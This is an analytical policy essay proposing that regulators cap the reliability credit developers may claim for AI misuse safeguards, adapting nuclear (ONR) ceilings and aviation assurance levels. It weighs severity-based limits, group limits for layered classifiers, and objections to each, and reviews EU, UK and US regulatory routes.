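No regulator limits the reliability that a developer may claim for an AI safeguard, and there seems to be no published proposal to do so. Several writers have proposed related rules, mostly limits on how often an AI system may fail. Ceilings on reliability credit come from nuclear practice, and nobody has yet tried them on AI.

### The nearest proposals

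*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems in two stages. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical tool called RoMA then estimates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is low enough. RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records, for each copy, the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong answer. It fits a normal curve to those values, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would cross a set confidence level.

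The authority's threshold is the worst performance it will accept, whereas a ceiling is the best performance a developer may claim. Suppose the authority accepts a failure probability of 10^-3 and the tool reports 10^-7. The system passes, and the developer can use 10^-7 in a later calculation, even though the figure comes from the tail of a fitted curve rather than from tens of millions of tests. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normal curve does not suit every kind of input. RoMA also covers only accidental errors, so a certificate would provide no evidence about jailbreaks.

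Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, had already suggested that an AI component's errors should count against the failure budget of its safety integrity level. For example, if a function may fail on 1% of demands and its hardware accounts for 0.2%, the model may account for up to 0.8%. This also limits failures rather than the reliability that may be claimed.

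*Safety Cases* (2024) is closer to nuclear regulation in spirit. It recommends setting lower acceptable probabilities for more extreme risks and publishing guidelines like ONR's safety assessment principles. Regulators would also review a "risk case" alongside each safety case, putting the AI system "on trial". None of these recommendations limits the reliability figure a developer can assume for a classifier.

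### A rule in four parts

ONR's limits suggest a rule with a weak default, limits that depend on the severity of harm, a limit for groups of similar safeguards, and a procedure for earning more credit.

The default is the easiest part to copy. A developer without proper evidence for a safeguard would have to assume that it fails on three demands in ten, as nuclear operators do for an unjustified computer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives some support for starting with low credit, concluding that techniques for steering and constraining a model in use remain brittle and do not yet offer meaningful assurance. For ordinary users the default is probably pessimistic, but a developer could replace it with little testing, since 44 representative harmful requests without a miss support a failure rate of 10^-1. The default is far too generous against someone with a working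 jailbreak, because the safeguard then fails nearly every time. Regulators should therefore give safeguards no credit against attackers by default.

Severity limits for AI need a different basis from ONR's. ONR allows more credit to computers with more important functions because operators build them by stricter methods. AI developers have no comparable scale of methods, so a regulator that copied the scheme would give the most credit to safeguards against the worst harms without justification. Those safeguards may warrant less credit, because people who want to cause mass casualties may try harder than people who want an offensive joke, and genuine examples of requests for help with mass casualties are scarcer.

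| Harm if the safeguards fail | Limit for ordinary users | Limit for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and reversible, such as an offensive answer | None needed | None needed |
| Serious but limited, such as fraud against one company | 10^-2 | 10^-1 for a stated attacker and budget |
| Mass casualties | 10^-1 | 10^-1 for a novice with a stated budget, no credit for an expert |

The figures are only illustrations, but a large developer could reach all of them by testing.

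A developer of a dangerous model could claim less credit for its safeguards and would have to meet a stricter target. Suppose ten novices a year would seek help with a weapon, and one in 20 would succeed with the unprotected model. The expected rate is 0.5 successes a year, which a credit of 10^-1 reduces to 0.05. If the regulator tolerates only 0.001, the developer would have to reduce the rate by another factor of 50 with barriers of a different kind, or withhold the capability.

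The group limit survives the transfer best, because the reason for it is the same in both fields. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed control scheme for high-impact generative AI, includes a proof that supports it. Let γ be the probability of a shared cause that could defeat every layer at once, and let ε be the failure probability of each of n layers when no such cause is present. Then, if the layers otherwise fail independently,

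P(all fail) ≤ γ + (1 − γ)ε^n.

A developer who relies only on these assumptions can't claim a joint failure probability below γ, however many layers it adds. With three layers, each with a failure probability of 10^-2, and a target of 10^-4, γ has to be below 0.99 × 10^-4. A fourth layer raises the permitted γ only to just under 10^-4. The proof doesn't give a value for γ, so the regulator still has to choose one or ask the developer to measure it.

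ONR's procedure for earning more credit would need the most change for AI. Half of it depends on checking each stage of development against a complete specification, which trained safeguards usually lack. But ONR also has an approach for equipment without reliability data, in which the operator examines all the relevant scientific and technical issues, reviews precedents, commissions an independent assessment where the item is complex, and periodically reviews new developments. None of those steps requires a specification, and an AI regulator could adopt them almost unchanged.

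The regulator could add outside tests of the whole set of safeguards and a count of the requests that two layers both miss. *SAGE* puts such measurements in a "manifest", an authorisation document for one combination of model, prompt, tools and routing. The manifest also covers access controls, monitoring, security and the ability to return to an earlier version, and it has an expiry date. This format would suit reliability credit that ends when the safeguard changes.

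Under a ceiling, more tests of the same kind should eventually stop earning credit. For instance, tests of the whole set of safeguards might let a developer claim a pfd no lower than 10^-3 against ordinary users. To claim a lower pfd, it would need a different kind of barrier.

### What a ceiling would do well

A ceiling allows for the possibility that the argument behind a figure is wrong. Suppose tests support a pfd of 10^-4, but there is a 2% chance that the tests are unsound, perhaps because the requests were unrepresentative. If they are unsound, nobody knows anything about the pfd, so the cautious assumption is that it is 1. The failure probability to assume for the next demand is then

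0.98 × 10^-4 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.02.

A hundred times as many tests of the same kind would leave the result at 0.02. To lower it, the developer has to reduce the doubt or limit its consequences. Strigini (2025), in workshop slides, describes limiting the consequences with "backup claims", such as a claim of 10^-4 that still holds if the main claim of 10^-7 is wrong. If separate evidence showed that the pfd in the example was no worse than 0.1 even if the tests were unsound, the result would fall to about 0.002. Strigini thinks regulators are right to welcome such evidence, although it would be superfluous if the main claim were certain.

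A fixed limit covers even weaknesses that nobody has noticed, whereas a case-by-case discount could cover only those an inspector noticed.

The group limit removes the reward for stacking similar layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes "multiple independent and overlapping layers" in its definition of defence in depth, but a safety case needs to establish that the layers are independent. The report also concludes that layers of flawed techniques can offer much stronger protection than one. That is compatible with a group limit, since a second classifier may well prevent harm before anyone has measured how much. Developers might respond to the limit by describing near copies as different kinds of safeguard, so the regulator would have to judge the similarity for itself.

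Auditors could easily check a ceiling by comparing each credit in the safety case with a published list. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no established mechanism exists for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release, so even a crude check would be an advance. However, a ceiling covers only one number in the calculation. A developer whose credit is capped could still make its calculated risk ten times lower by estimating 1,000 harmful requests a year instead of 10,000. The regulator would also need rules for estimating harmful requests, and those are harder to audit.

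A ceiling also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows far more about the safeguards than an inspector does. But if developers could not practicably gather enough evidence to meet that burden, the ceiling would ban some products without anyone having argued for a ban. This is one reason to publish the procedure for earning credit together with the limits.

### Objections to a ceiling

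No evidence shows that 10^-2 is the right number for AI. ONR's 10^-4 is also a judgement, but the nuclear profession settled on it after long experience with protection computers, and there is no comparable experience with AI safeguards.

A regulator could set a ceiling using the same kind of calculation as the one with the 2% doubt. It could collect developers' past claims about safeguards and count how many turned out badly wrong within six months of release. If three in 30 did, the doubt would be about 10%, and a credit of 10^-2 would be too generous unless the developer had a good backup claim. With only 30 cases, though, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Until a regulator has a record like this, any ceiling should be provisional and have a review date.

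Another worry is that everyone will claim the limit. A developer whose classifier misses 5% of harmful requests might report 10^-2 because the regulator appears to consider it normal. Most claims for class 1 nuclear systems probably are at or near the limit, but an operator has to pass the full two-part procedure to get that credit. The default could similarly require AI developers to justify their claims. A developer without evidence would get 3 × 10^-1, and one with evidence would get the limit or the figure its tests support, whichever is worse. The rule would fail if auditors checked only that a claim stayed within the limit.

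Numbers may also make a safety case look more precise than it is. ONR cites the nuclear standard IEC 61513, which describes software reliability as "usually a qualitative measure". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a related problem with calculating confidence in a whole argument. Some methods assume that the claims are independent and that all of them must be true, so adding any uncertain claim lowers the total. With ten claims at 95% confidence each, the total is about 60%. An eleventh reduces it to 57%, even if the developer added it to make the argument more complete.

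The claims may not be independent either. In the paper's example, the same team might detect new cyberattacks, update the safety case, and take the system offline. If it updates the safety case quickly, it has more time to take the system offline, so success at one task makes success at the next more likely.

A ceiling is less prone to this problem than most numbers, because a regulator would state it in powers of ten and use it to override more precise figures. But it would require pfds from developers who now publish none, and readers may trust those figures more than they should. The objection is fairly strong for safeguards under attack, where a pfd means little unless the attacker and their budget are specified, and weaker for a vision model in a warehouse, where engineers can count misses.

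Developers may also complain that improving a safeguard beyond the limit would get them no extra credit. Under a limit of 10^-2, a classifier that misses one request in 1,000 gets the same credit as one that misses one in 100. This would rarely matter at first, since the miss rates that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 were both above one in 100, but it would matter more as safeguards improved.

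Nuclear operators have a reason to improve their systems beyond the limit because they have a separate legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. ONR expects an operator to explain why further measures on a computer system would not be reasonable, however much credit the system already has. An AI regulator that copied the ceiling without such a duty would weaken developers' incentive to improve their safeguards. It could instead set a minimum standard and raise it as the best safeguards improve, though this would put more pressure on the worst developers than on the best.

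The most serious objection is that a ceiling on reliability credit does not limit harm. Unlike a nuclear operator, an AI developer may have no risk target to meet, in which case it could release a model however little credit its safeguards receive. A ceiling therefore needs to be paired with a limit on total risk.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a modelling paper, studies a limit on the hazard. Such a limit fixes the risk and lets the pace of development vary, whereas reserving a fixed share of computing power for safety research fixes the dates but not the risk. In simulations with ten versions of the safety technology, rules that moved computing power into safety research early lowered risk most consistently, while rules that delayed development late did so less consistently. The results come from a model, not from any company's record, but they show that a hazard limit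 requires someone to know how much safety work reduces the hazard. A developer with an optimistic estimate could meet the limit on paper, and a ceiling on credit would limit how optimistic that estimate could be.

### Rules without a failure rate

Aviation avoids assigning a failure rate to software. Engineers set numerical targets for whole functions. Levy and Perl give the example of flight control, which may fail no more than once in a billion hours. The software then gets an assurance level, which determines how much specification, testing and review its developers must do, so no one has to defend a probability of failure on demand that nobody can measure.

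The European regulator EASA went further for learned components. Its 2024 concept paper initially excluded them from the highest assurance levels because experience with the guidance was limited and there was not yet an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. It also ruled out lowering the assurance level of parts inside an AI component, so an applicant could not use two learned parts at a low level in place of one at a higher level. This rule has much the same purpose as a group limit.

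The policy is still changing. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft of the next issue, open for comment until 12 August, which extends the policy to advanced automation that may operate with no person present. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft, an AI that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case, and no reduction would be allowed where a failure would be catastrophic. If that account is right, EASA is considering its own procedure for earning credit, based on the harm a system prevents as well as how rarely it fails.

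Assurance levels work only if engineers know which methods qualify for the highest level. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a literature review that found no single method of certifying machine learning sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal proof, monitoring during operation and limits on the system's architecture each covered only some of the objectives. A general-purpose assistant also has no single role to which regulators could assign a level.

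Instead of setting a number, a regulator could require a barrier of a different kind. Under European nuclear regulators' common reference levels, which ONR reproduces, an operator that cannot demonstrate the integrity of a protection computer with high confidence must already provide a diverse means of doing the same job.

This rule deals with attackers better than a ceiling does. The developer only has to show that another barrier remains when a jailbreak succeeds, not estimate how often that will happen. An inspector can also check that the barrier exists and see how it works. But the rule doesn't set how strong the barrier must be, so an identity check that keeps out half of the harmful requests would satisfy it as well as one that keeps out 99%. For some harms, such as persuasion by text alone, a developer may struggle to find any barrier that doesn't involve judging the text. Regulators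 could combine the rule with a severity limit, requiring the unlike barrier for mass-casualty harms and setting a numerical limit on the learned layers.

The remaining alternative applies to the model's capabilities before anyone assesses its safeguards, as the thresholds in developers' frameworks do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts how regulators have used computing power as a rough proxy for capability. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and a 2023 US executive order required reports above 10^26. Levy and Perl note that a 2025 order revoked the 2023 one.

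A threshold can stop development or release early, while a ceiling has no effect until there is a safety case to apply it to. Thresholds also need no estimate of how often safeguards fail. But most thresholds trigger a demand for adequate safeguards instead of a halt, and whoever decides what is adequate can still be overconfident. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, existing thresholds also determine little about who may obtain a dangerous capability. The two rules could be combined, with a developer that crossed a threshold using a ceiling on credit to judge its safeguards.

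### Who could apply a ceiling

ONR's policy is that AI is subject to the same regulatory principles as any other technology (ONR, 2024). When AI performs a safety function, ONR expects operators to apply familiar concepts such as defence in depth and an independent system. Nuclear safety cases already include numerical claims, so ONR could apply a limit to a learned component without new legislation. In 2024 no British nuclear site used AI for a critical safety or security function, so the question of a limit had not yet arisen in practice. The review of ONR's computer guide, due in December 2026, would be a good time to state how the existing limits apply to trained models.

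ONR's powers cover only nuclear safety, security and transport. The UK's AI Security Institute has far more experience of testing general-purpose models, but it has no power to reject a developer's safety case. It could publish the credit it considers reasonable for each type of safeguard, and developers and other regulators could adopt the figures voluntarily.

In the European Union, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and under the AI Act's timetable the European Commission's power to fine their providers began in August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk, and they can show that they comply by following the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code calls for risk estimates and for criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risk, but it allows qualitative estimates, so a developer can comply without reporting a probability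 of failure on demand (pfd).

The code's acceptance criteria must include a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty about how well mitigations work and the chance that someone gets round them. A ceiling would be one way to set that margin, and the AI Office could probably recommend figures in guidance. Levy and Perl's broader complaint still applies, since neither the Act nor the other major frameworks they reviewed set a measurable level of acceptable risk. Without one, a developer could apply the ceiling, get a worse estimate, and still call it acceptable.

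The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI in recruitment or law enforcement, suit learned components better. Providers must declare each system's accuracy in its instructions. An assessor could discount a declared accuracy of 99.9% on a test set, though the provider need not use that figure in any calculation of harm.

American state laws are a possible route because some involve outside review. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. If those audits test a developer against its own published framework, an auditor could enforce a ceiling only where the framework contains a numerical claim. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering their capability thresholds and mitigations, but doesn't prescribe a failure rate. A state could get such a claim by requiring developers to report a pfd for each safeguard they rely on, along with the attacker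 and budget that figure assumes.

At the federal level, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. An external auditor or evaluator will assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). A classifier that misses 5% of dangerous requests might pass that test if the company never intended it to do better. The accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method (*US AI accord*, Business Standard), so two auditors could credit identical safeguards with very different reliability.

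The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could adopt a shared limit at those meetings, and they have some reason to, because it would stop a competitor from justifying an early release by multiplying optimistic figures. But they also have a reason to set the limit where it would never affect them. The accord allows for governments later turning its steps into law. A legislature that did so could require both the numerical claim and the limit on it, neither of which the signatories have promised.
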